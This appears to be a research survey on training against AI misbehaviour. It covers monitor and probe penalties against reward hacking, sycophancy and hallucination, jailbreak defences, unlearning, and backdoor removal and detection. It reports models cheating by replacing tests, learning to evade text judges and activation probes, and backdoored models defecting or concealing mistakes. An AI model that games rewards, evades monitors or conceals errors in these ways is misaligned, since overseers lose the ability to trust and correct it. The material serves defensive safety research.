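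Both monitors had seemed reasonably accurate beforehand, with the judge right on 86% of held-out responses and the probe on 76%. To find out how much accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating and improved performance at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

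Some simple arithmetic explains part of this. A successful cheat earns 3.5, an honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles plus 3 if it is correct, and a flag costs 3. The model solves about 35% of problems at the point where cheating starts to spread. With a 90% accurate simulated monitor, the average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3 × 0.9 = 0.80

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.25

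Wong and colleagues give these two figures. Applying the same calculation to the error rates they measured for the real monitors gives the last two rows of this table:

| Monitor | Cheats flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Reward for cheating | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
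| Text judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Activation probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe missed so many cheats that cheating earned more reward than honest work from the start, before the model had learned to evade anything. With the judge, cheating and honest work earned about the same. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, because a monitor that rarely flags honest work can be right most of the time even if it misses many cheats.

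Error rates are only part of the explanation, though. By this arithmetic, the 70% simulated monitor should have done about as badly as the probe and much worse than the judge, yet it did at least as well as both. Its mistakes were random, so the model could not learn which cheats would go undetected. The real monitors made systematic mistakes, and their accuracy fell as the model found those mistakes.

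A comparison of judges supports this explanation. GLM 5.1, a larger model, had almost the same error rates as the Qwen judge before training, but models trained against it cheated less and solved 19.4% of the new problems. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped the Qwen judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

Evasion of one judge also carried over to others. In three runs where the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30–34%, although the model had never trained against them. A developer who uses one judge to penalise the model and another to audit it therefore does not have an independent check.

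### Evasion in the text, then in the activations

Cundy and Gleave's models escaped their detector by semantic evasion. When the probe reads the model in training, the model can also escape by changing the activations it computes for the same text (representation evasion). To separate the two, Wong and colleagues ran each response through both the trained model and the original one:

representation drift = probe score on the trained model − probe score on the original model

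If a cheating response scores 0.4 on the trained model and 0.7 on the original, the drift is −0.3. The text is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the weights. A low score on the original model instead indicates semantic evasion.

In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned to write cheats that the probe missed (semantic evasion). Cheating then became its dominant behaviour, and its activations drifted only after that, with an average drift of −0.24. A frozen reader would have removed the drift from the scores, but it would probably not have prevented the cheating, which had spread before the drift began.

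As in Fel and colleagues' number puzzle, detaching the score did not prevent drift. The section on how a penalised concept can survive discusses why. The drift was fairly local. The penalty used a probe at layer 22 of 36, and other probes trained on the same data showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9 and slightly higher scores at layers 27 and 35.

A more specialised probe suppressed cheating much better. The researchers trained it on responses from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat, and it flagged 92% of cheats in a held-out test. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, no cheating broke out and the activations did not drift. In seven runs with the training data in a new order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the average drift was −0.32. A developer is unlikely to use this method in a large training run, because the model first has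 to learn to cheat to provide examples for the probe.

Drift can occur even if the model never cheats. In one run, a probe with a low threshold initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them honest. The flags gradually disappeared as the activations drifted. Afterwards, the probe could detect only 48% of the cheats in a separate set of responses, down from 89%. A developer who watched only the flags and the outputs would have missed this and thought the run a complete success.

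A first round of these experiments, in December 2025, gave more encouraging results. Over three runs of 200 steps, a linear probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating, while cheating broke out in one run with a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. The probe may have detected an early sign of cheating. The later experiments do not rule out this explanation, because they used different probes as well as more and longer runs, but they do show that three successful runs are weak evidence.

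### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues measured the strength of a monitor's signal by the size of its penalties relative to the ordinary reward:

dominance = |penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|)

They averaged this over the first 20 training steps, before cheating emerged. They then varied it by changing the penalty size, the flagging threshold, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or proportional to the monitor's score.

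With weak penalties, the model learned to cheat despite occasionally losing reward. The arithmetic above explains this too. If a flag reduces the reward by only 1.5, a cheat still earns 2.0 under a perfect monitor, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt.

Stronger penalties reduced cheating but made probe evasion worse. The strongest penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had double the usual weight. Under it, 40% of runs collapsed, and the model stopped attempting the problems. When nearly every response loses reward, the model can earn the most by writing something worthless that the monitor doesn't flag. The runs that collapsed against probes had an average drift of −0.62, a much larger drift than in the other runs.

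The evidence for this trade-off is stronger for weak penalties allowing cheating than for strong penalties causing evasion. Dominance had a correlation of −0.65 with cheating but only −0.24 with drift, where negative drift means more evasion. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a weak penalty will fail, but it is harder to predict how much evasion a stronger one will cause.

### Dropping flagged responses

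Screening drops a flagged response from the calculation of advantages instead of penalising it. Suppose the model writes two successful cheats for the same problem and the probe flags only the first. With a penalty, the first gets a reward of 0.5 and the second gets 3.5, so the update reinforces whatever kept the second from being flagged, which may include a difference in activations. Screening leaves out the first response, so the update doesn't compare the two.

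Screening with probes eliminated representation drift but not cheating, because a cheat that the probe misses still earns the full reward. Screening with judges had no benefit.

Even perfect labels did not always prevent cheating. When Wong and colleagues dropped every response that met their definition of reward hacking, the model still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. The definition covered only responses that replaced the tests and gave a wrong solution. Responses that replaced the tests but solved the problem were still rewarded in training, so the model learned to replace the tests. Discarding attempts in Fel and colleagues' number puzzle had the same weakness.

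### Easier problems

Giving the model easier problems reduced cheating without any change to the monitor. On the standard set, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time, all ten unmonitored runs ended in cheating. On the easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, six did, and in those six the cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs made almost no difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some cheating, not just delayed it.

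With a simulated monitor that is 90% accurate, cheating earns less expected reward than honest work only on problems the model can solve more than 20% of the time. Training with a monitor that works well on average may therefore still reward cheating on the hardest problems. Wu and Tang's finding that cheating returns when correct solutions are scarce is consistent with this.

### Medical advice and biographies

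Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other environments. In the first, a patient asks a medical question and suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model receives a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. Cheating here means sycophancy, which the model learns even though a correct answer earns a higher reward.

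At their original thresholds, both monitors caught fewer than one in five sycophantic answers in a held-out test. The probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy, and the judge penalty reduced it only somewhat. The researchers then lowered the thresholds, replaced the hardest questions with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and used the probe for screening instead of penalties.

With these changes, the probe reduced sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, and the judge by 23.2. Both brought it down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe's new threshold flagged 75% of sycophantic answers in the held-out test but also 48% of the others. Despite the loss of so many good answers, the model's medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

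In the second environment, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. It earns reward for the number of factual claims, the share of them that Wikipedia supports, and the quality of the writing. The loophole is that the number of claims counts double, which leads the model to invent facts. The average scores, each from 0 to 1, show what happened:

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
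|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With the loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| With the improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| With the improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The improved judge eliminated cheating, cutting its rate by 86.2 points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. Even with the judge, correctness remained well below the level reached without the loophole. The probe, built from a dataset of labelled hallucinations, caught 68% of cheats in the held-out test but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

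The judge clearly outperformed the probe in one environment, but this does not prove that text is generally the better place to measure. The judge was a much larger model than Qwen3-4B and could draw on knowledge of famous people. The experiment also used one monitor as a penalty and the other for screening. A probe trained on better data might have performed better.

All of these results come from one small model that wrote no chain of thought before its answers. The researchers knew every loophole in advance and could label each response, which is rarely possible in practice. The tests also used the same kinds of loophole as training, so they give little evidence of how the model would behave in conditions that training did not sample.

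### A second comparison with a text judge

Another version of Wu and Tang's study, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), slightly favours the internal signal. It adds a text judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, to the comparison of penalties based on a shortcut direction. The judge received only a general question about whether the response appeared to exploit the evaluator.

| Penalty | Cheating, Phi-4-mini | Cheating, Llama-3.2-3B | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini | Problems solved, Llama-3.2-3B |
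|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Text judge | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| Internal, additive | 64.8% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Internal, multiplicative | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |

The best internal penalty beat the judge by 7 to 9 points, but the judge beat the additive internal penalty by much more. Both internal penalties use the same score from the same activations, so the formula that turned the score into a penalty mattered more here than the choice between activations and text. The researchers chose the strength of the internal penalty after testing several values on Phi-4-mini, but describe no similar search for the judge. They attribute the judge's weaker result to the fact that it acts only at inference time, but this is hard to reconcile with their description of it as a training penalty.

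This internal signal did much better than the probe of Wong and colleagues, even though the two programming tasks are nearly the same. One likely reason is that the two methods targeted different concepts. Wu and Tang found that their shortcut direction separated cheating from other responses with an AUC of 0.97, while the scores for a deception direction overlapped considerably. Wong and colleagues trained their probe mostly on deception and sycophancy. The model may represent rewriting a test function more as a shortcut than as a lie, in which case a deception probe was a poor choice.

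### Matching outputs or matching activations

A developer can also compare the two approaches without a probe or a judge that the model might learn to fool. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond the same way to a prompt with or without an irrelevant cue. For sycophancy, the cue was a user's preference for a wrong answer. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, it was the text wrapped around a harmful request.

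Both methods start from a clean prompt, which the model already handles well, and a wrapped version with the cue added. In the output version, called bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers the clean prompt. Training then makes that answer y more probable after the wrapped prompt:

output loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The activation version, activation consistency training, uses no answers at all. It makes the activations on the wrapped prompt resemble those that the original model computed on the clean one:

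activation loss = average over t and l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(wrapped) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(clean)‖²

Here t is the token position, l is the layer and h⁰ comes from a fixed copy of the initial model. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share, because training on all positions was unstable.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked that matching activations could work. They copied activations from clean prompts into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped versions. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%, so they applied the loss to every layer.

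The table gives the results of training. "Resists" is the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong answer, and "jailbroken" is the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on one of two test sets.

| Model | Resists: untrained | Resists: activations | Resists: outputs | Jailbroken: untrained | Jailbroken: activations | Jailbroken: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
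| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy, but matching outputs worked much better against jailbreaks. Matching outputs also made the models more cautious. On two small sets of harmless requests that look harmful, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered an average of 75.5% after output training and 88.3% after activation training, down from about 94% before either. Combining the two losses gave nearly the same result as the output loss alone, perhaps because the activation loss had a very small weight.

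The researchers had expected activation training to be either impossible or much more effective, and say they were wrong. Training only on shared final tokens may have limited its effect, since some jailbreaks add text at the end of the prompt and leave few shared tokens to match. The result is therefore stronger evidence about this activation loss than about activation training in general.

The two methods produced different internal changes even where they made the model similarly resistant to sycophancy, so a test of answers alone would not distinguish the resulting models. In Gemma 3 4B, output training moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while activation training hardly reduced the output loss.

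Either method could help with the accounting assistant, which already reports honestly on ordinary prompts. The developer would add the remark about the logs to those prompts and train the assistant to respond as it does without the remark. But the developer would have to know which remark to add. If the assistant also behaved badly on the ordinary prompts, training would make it behave badly with or without the remark, which is why Irpan and colleagues removed such prompts from their jailbreak data.

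### When activations carry extra information

In all these comparisons, a reader with enough knowledge could see the misbehaviour in the text, and in such cases a probe may have little to add. In a much smaller experiment in 2026, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer. The model never found this flaw until the prompt included the wrong answer as a hint. After about five training steps with the hint, it was copying it every time.

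A linear probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint identified every case and took almost no computation. The probe could not give an early warning either, because its AUC was only 0.565 at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to write. When the researcher changed the checker to require several lines of working, hoping to produce a better disguised cheat, the model learned to do the arithmetic honestly. These were single runs of a tiny model, but they illustrate why probes are difficult to test, since the cheats that emerge easily in training tend to be obvious.

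In principle, activations can contain information that the text lacks. A model computes them from the prompt, the response so far and its weights. A judge can read the prompt and the response, so any information available only to the probe must come from the weights. This information matters when different internal processes could produce the same text.

Suppose the accounting assistant's report leaves out a mistake, either because the assistant never noticed it or because it noticed and concealed it. If the report is identical in both cases, a judge that reads only the report must score them the same, and an output penalty would discourage honest oversights as much as deception. A probe could distinguish the two cases if it detected that the assistant had represented the mistake. Deliberate underperformance poses the same problem, since a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model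 could have given the right one. The probes in *Telling FIBS* did worst on deliberate underperformance, so the information may be present but hard to detect.

Even without extra information, a probe can be worth using because it is cheaper than a judge, as it was for Prasad and colleagues.

Before training on a probe, a developer can test which of these advantages it offers. The test uses pairs of identical reports. In one case the assistant missed a mistake, and in the other it found the mistake and was told to leave it out. The first case needs a similar instruction about a nonexistent mistake, so that the instruction alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. If the probe gives both reports the same score, it doesn't help detect this kind of concealment, and a judge would work as well.

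## Regularising activations without a probe, and its use against backdoors

A probe penalty depends on the developer finding a direction for a concept, and on that direction staying accurate during training. Other internal penalties need no direction, because they compare whole activations with a target. In activation consistency training, for example, the target is the activation that the original model computes on a clean prompt. In two methods from 2024, the developer instead collects texts of an unwanted kind and trains the model so that its activations on them move away from their original values.

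### Rerouting harmful activations

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for protecting models against jailbreaks. Training on known jailbreaks often fails to stop new ones. Zou and colleagues argue that the activations behind a harmful answer do not depend on which prompt elicited it. If so, training that disrupts those activations should also work against unforeseen prompts, which could include prompts containing a backdoor's trigger.

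Their method, representation rerouting, uses one set of harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations and refusals. The model in training and a frozen copy of the original both process each text, and the loss compares their activations:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h(harmful), h⁰(harmful)))

retain loss = ‖h(ordinary) − h⁰(ordinary)‖

L = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

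Here h comes from the model in training, h⁰ comes from the frozen copy, and t is the current step out of T. The rerouting loss has all the weight at the start, and the two losses have equal weight by the end.

Suppose the original activation on a harmful answer is (3, 4). The cosine similarity is 1 before training, so the rerouting loss is 1. If training moves the activation to (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the original, the loss falls to 0. Moving it further, to (−3, −4), leaves the loss at 0. The loss also doesn't depend on the activation's length, so it is 0 at (40, −30) too. Zou and colleagues observed that rerouted activations often became much longer.

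A model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally refuses a harmful request, so a text that includes the request may produce the activations of a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from the harmful texts and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the ordinary texts so that training would preserve the model's refusals.

They compared rerouting with a nonlinear probe that monitors an unchanged model and replaces the answer with a refusal if any token looks harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

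| Attack | Mistral-7B | With probe | Rerouted | Llama-3-8B | With probe | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 12.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Optimised nonsense text in the prompt | 88.7 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Altered input vectors | 92.1 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Average of five settings | 80.6 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 32.6 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

Rerouting did better on average, but the probe gave most of the same protection without changing any weights. The comparison favours the probe, because the attackers did not know about it and so did not try to fool it.

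Rerouting also worked when the attacker wrote the opening words of the harmful answer, reducing the attack's success rate from 95.0% to 4.9% for Mistral and from 84.9% to 3.3% for Llama. A version of Mistral adversarially trained on prompts still complied 46.9% of the time. Rerouting reduced general ability only slightly, though the rerouted Llama refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%.

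With this method, the developer no longer has to guess the prompts, but still has to know which kinds of bad answers to train against. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful texts into six categories and trained a separate model on each. How well a model resisted another category depended largely on how similar that category was to the one it was trained on.

The strongest claim made for circuit breakers was that rerouting takes away a model's ability to produce harmful output. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to the attack on input vectors, and the changed attack succeeded every time. The rerouted model could therefore still produce harmful answers from some inputs, though this doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks would work, because the attack replaces tokens with arbitrary vectors that no user could type.

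### Scrambling dangerous knowledge

Rerouting developed from an earlier method for making models forget. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They then introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to reduce a model's knowledge of the biological and cyber topics. Its loss is

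forget loss = average over tokens of ‖h(dangerous) − c r‖²

retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h(ordinary) − h⁰(ordinary)‖²

L = forget loss + α × retain loss

The vector r has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along r the activations should go. On dangerous texts, training replaces the model's usual activation with a long, meaningless one, which later layers process poorly. On ordinary texts, the retain loss keeps the activation where it was. Li and colleagues computed the loss at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it.

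After this training, Yi-34B's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions and from 49.7% to 29.0% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25% on either set. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. This loss was concentrated in related subjects, with large drops in introductory virology and computer security.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such problems to RMU's lack of selectivity. RMU disturbs the whole activation regardless of which features it contains, so it cannot easily separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge that shares the same activations.

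Li and colleagues had some evidence that the dangerous knowledge was gone. At every layer, linear probes trained on the new model's activations answered the questions only slightly better than chance. On two test prompts, an automated attack broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the new version after 2,500 steps. But since RMU had changed only three layers, they acknowledged that it perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

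### Removed, or harder to reach

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this possibility. They define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact from a model, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from what they would have been if the answer were 1949. In symbols,

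I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no information about the other.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They took a set of facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, and applied the unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Retraining could not have taught the model the remaining facts, so any that returned must have been in the weights all along. They measured

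recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For example, if the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the recovery rate is 89%. A model guessing among four options would have a recovery rate of 36%, so a low rate need not be near zero.

RMU was compared with two methods that act on outputs. One lowers the probability of texts that contain the facts, and the other trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on other knowledge to 25%, retraining brought the facts back.

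The methods differed on facts the model had learned more recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people, then tried to make it forget them. The recovery rate remained high for RMU but was below 35% for the two output methods. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model scored close to 100%, the output methods had removed nearly all of this information. On this one dataset, output training removed information that RMU's internal loss only hid.

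The result also limits what a probe can establish after internal training. RMU stops the knowledge from appearing in activations when the model reads a question, so a probe finds nothing even though the weights still contain the knowledge. Deeb and Roger make this point about linear probes and note that other researchers extracted knowledge from RMU models with hand-written jailbreaks. Their own test can't prove that knowledge has been removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others.

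A developer could adapt the test to a disposition. Suppose training seems to have stopped the accounting assistant from concealing its mistakes when someone mentions the logs. The developer could retrain a copy to conceal duplicate payments on ordinary prompts, then check whether mentioning the logs makes it conceal other kinds of mistake. As a control, the developer would need to give the same retraining to an assistant that never had the backdoor, because learning to conceal one kind of mistake could make a model more likely to conceal others.

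### When a backdoor is silent

The losses above are computed on texts that produce the unwanted activations, but a developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger may have no such texts.

Let u measure how strongly the assistant's activations indicate that nobody will keep the logs, and suppose the assistant reports honestly with probability σ(4 − wu), where the weight w determines how much u affects the report. Here w is 3. On ordinary prompts u is 0, and the assistant is honest 98% of the time. The remark raises u to 2, which lowers the rate to 12%.

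Now suppose the developer trains the assistant to report honestly, with the loss −log σ(4 − wu). The gradient for w is

u × (1 − σ(4 − wu))

On ordinary prompts this is zero, because u is zero. The gradient of an internal penalty of u² with respect to the feature is 2u, which is also zero. Neither penalty changes w, however long training lasts, so the backdoor stays intact.

Real features are seldom exactly zero, and training on ordinary prompts can weaken a backdoor by changing weights it shares with other behaviour. But this effect is accidental, and *Sleeper Agents* showed that a developer cannot count on it. An internal penalty has an advantage here only if the developer can find or create activations like those the trigger produces.

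Rerouting could provide them in some cases. The developer could write dishonest reports, leave out the remark, as Zou and colleagues removed the requests from their harmful texts, and reroute the activations that the reports produce. This might work for a report that contains an invented figure. But a report that omits a mistake can read exactly like an honest one, so the text alone may not produce the activations that need to change.

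### Perturbing activations until the behaviour appears

Latent adversarial training creates the missing activations artificially. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model at a chosen layer. The earlier part, f, turns a prompt x into an activation, and the later part, g, turns the activation into an output. Training then solves

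min over weights of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct response to prompt xᵢ. The inner optimisation keeps the weights fixed and searches for the change δ to the activation that does most harm to the correct response, up to a maximum size of ε. The outer optimisation keeps that change in place and updates the weights so that the model gives the correct response anyway. The two steps then repeat.

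In the example above, with ε = 2, the inner search raises u from 0 to 2 on an ordinary prompt. This raises the loss from 0.02 to 2.13 and the gradient for w from zero to 1.76. One step of size 0.5 then reduces w from 3 to 2.12. After that step, the assistant reports honestly 44% of the time when someone mentions the logs, up from 12%, even though the remark never appeared in training.

This method computes its loss from the model's response, so it is an output penalty. It uses the activations to vary the conditions under which the model responds, but doesn't penalise them directly. The method therefore supports training that intervenes on a model's internal representations, but not the claim that misbehaviour is better measured in activations than in outputs.

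The inner search can fail for the same reason as an ordinary penalty. It usually follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. At u = 0 this gradient is only about 0.05, but it points the right way. If the backdoor switched on sharply once u passed 1, the gradient at 0 would give the search no guidance. A real activation also has thousands of coordinates, and the most damaging change within the limit may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the activations the search finds could not arise from any real input, so part of the training may correct failures that would never happen.

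Their experiments gave mixed results. In each one, they implanted backdoors in a model and then fine-tuned it on clean data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to the activations. To compare the methods fairly, they plotted performance on clean data against resistance to the backdoors and measured the area under the curve formed by the best results.

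Latent adversarial training improved the area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for an image classifier with backdoors triggered by a small patch. The advantage was only 1.5% when the triggers were natural objects, and 1.0% for a text classifier. A remark about logs is probably more like the natural objects than the patch, which is a conspicuous artificial signal.

In the experiment closest to the accounting assistant case, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat, using 25 examples for each to link a keyword to a nonsensical reply. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 good responses while perturbing the activations at layer 4 of 32. This latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than the alternative with one set of conversations but worse with another, even though the backdoors were the same. In some runs, every method they tried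 made the backdoors stronger.

In the text experiments, the "ordinary" adversarial training also perturbed vectors, the input token embeddings, so the comparison was between an early point in the network and a slightly later one. The researchers measured the backdoors in Llama by the model's loss on the planted replies, which shows whether a reply became more or less likely but not the percentage of triggered prompts on which the backdoor still worked.

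Casper and colleagues also found the method sensitive to the choice of layer, and they offered no principled way to choose ε. If ε is too small, the search never reaches the activations that the trigger produces. If it is too large, the perturbation can erase information the model needs, and training may teach the model to ignore real differences between prompts.

### Searching for a particular behaviour

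The search above accepts any damage to the correct response. For the accounting assistant, gibberish may be easier to produce than a dishonest report, and training against gibberish would not help much. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) therefore directs the search towards a specified behaviour. In outline, the two steps become

inner: choose δ to make the bad response more likely

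outer: change the weights to make the good response more likely despite δ

The developer must supply an example of a dishonest report for each prompt but does not need to know the trigger. The researchers report that adding the technique to existing fine-tuning and adversarial training removes unwanted behaviour better than those methods do alone, with little or no loss in normal use. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, a later paper from 2025, also presents perturbation as a way to expose weaknesses without the inputs that would trigger them.

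Success in the inner step's targeted search does not prove that a backdoor exists, because with a large enough ε the search can probably make an honest assistant produce a dishonest report. The outer step would then train the honest assistant to resist a state it might never enter. To find out whether the training removed a real backdoor, researchers need to plant one in a model before the training and test the model afterwards with the actual trigger.

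### One shift for every prompt

*BEEAR* (2024) found that adding a trigger moves a model's internal embeddings by roughly the same amount in roughly the same direction, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. This narrows the search because a single shift can stand in for the unknown trigger on every prompt.

Suppose adding the remark about the logs changes the assistant's activation from (1, 0) to (1.1, 2) on one prompt and from (3, 1) to (2.9, 3.1) on another. The shifts are (0.1, 2) and (−0.1, 2.1), so adding (0, 2.05) to either original activation has almost the same effect as the remark. A developer who does not know the remark can search for a single shift that makes the assistant misbehave on many prompts, then train the assistant to behave well with that shift applied.

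This differs from Casper and colleagues' version of latent adversarial training, which looks for a separate change on each prompt. A change that only exploits a peculiarity of one invoice is unlikely to work on a thousand others, so the shared shift is more likely to resemble a trigger. The developer still has to describe the behaviour to look for, but *BEEAR* needs only a small set of such descriptions. *BEEAR* reports that the method mitigated several kinds of backdoor while preserving the model's helpfulness, and recommends applying it routinely before release, even to models with no known backdoor.

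The method is most convincing for triggers that are fixed phrases. An assistant might instead conceal mistakes when several facts together imply that no one will check its work, such as that an auditor has left and a deadline has passed. If each combination of facts shifted the activations differently, no single shift would represent them all.

### Consistency between layers

*CROW* (2024) takes a different approach and regularises the consistency of a model's internal representations. The simplest penalty of this kind compares each layer with the one before it:

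consistency loss = average over layers of (1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁))

If the activation goes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the penalty at that layer is 0.2, and if it goes to (0, 1), the penalty is 1. The developer adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss, which stops the model from reducing the penalty to zero by doing nothing in its later layers.

Unlike a penalty on a backdoor feature, this loss is nonzero on ordinary prompts, because activations change from layer to layer on every input. It can therefore still train the model when the backdoor is inactive. But its effect on the backdoor is indirect. Training reduces abrupt changes on the prompts it samples, and the developer has to hope that the trigger relies on an abrupt change that will shrink too.

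A backdoor trigger might cause sharp changes in activations between layers. In Gaperon-8B, for example, probes detected the triggered switch to French only at the very end of the network. But harmless computation can also require sharp changes, and a backdoor that developed gradually across many layers would incur only a small penalty. A developer could target backdoors more directly by perturbing the activations and penalising any resulting inconsistency.

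Backdoor defences performed inconsistently in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, so a developer should test any of these methods on a backdoor similar to the one they fear, rather than rely on results averaged over several other backdoors.

### Probes for sleeper agents

A backdoor may also be detectable in the activations before the model misbehaves. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers obtained a direction from pairs of short exchanges. In each pair, the user asks a question, such as whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one exchange and no in the other. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

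The resulting linear probes separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that would not, with an AUC above 0.99. They worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, whether the backdoor made the model insert vulnerable code or insult the user. The researchers' explanation is that whether a prompt will cause the model to defect, meaning to switch to its harmful behaviour, is a prominent linear feature of these models' activations.

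This does not solve the silent-feature problem by itself. The probe's score is high when the trigger is present, so a penalty on ordinary prompts would still have little to act on. The probe could still be used at deployment to stop a response before the model writes it, regardless of who found the trigger.

It could also help a developer find the trigger. Suppose 100 prompts in a collection of a million contain the remark about the logs, and the probe flags 99% of them and 1% of the others. These rates are invented, since an AUC does not determine either one. The probe would flag about 10,100 prompts, of which 99, or about one in a hundred, contain the remark. That is nearly a hundred times the original share. A developer could examine the flagged prompts, or oversample them in training so that an output penalty has many more chances to correct the behaviour.

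The probe's direction might also be useful in latent adversarial training. The developer could add it to the activations on ordinary prompts, instead of searching through thousands of coordinates, and train the model to behave well despite it. This would work only if the direction helps cause the defection, which the accuracy of Anthropic's probes does not establish.

### Inserted and natural backdoors

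All of these experiments study backdoors that researchers deliberately inserted. It is unclear whether a disposition that arose unintentionally, for instance because training rewarded an assistant for hiding its mistakes, would look similar inside the model. Anthropic's sleeper agents had to learn a sharp distinction between two kinds of prompt, and a prominent linear feature is a natural way to represent it. A model with a vaguer tendency might have no such feature.

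Probes sometimes fail even on inserted backdoors, as Gaperon-8B shows. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's probes used a different concept. But the two results suggest that a probe's success on one inserted backdoor is weak evidence about another, and even weaker evidence about a natural one.

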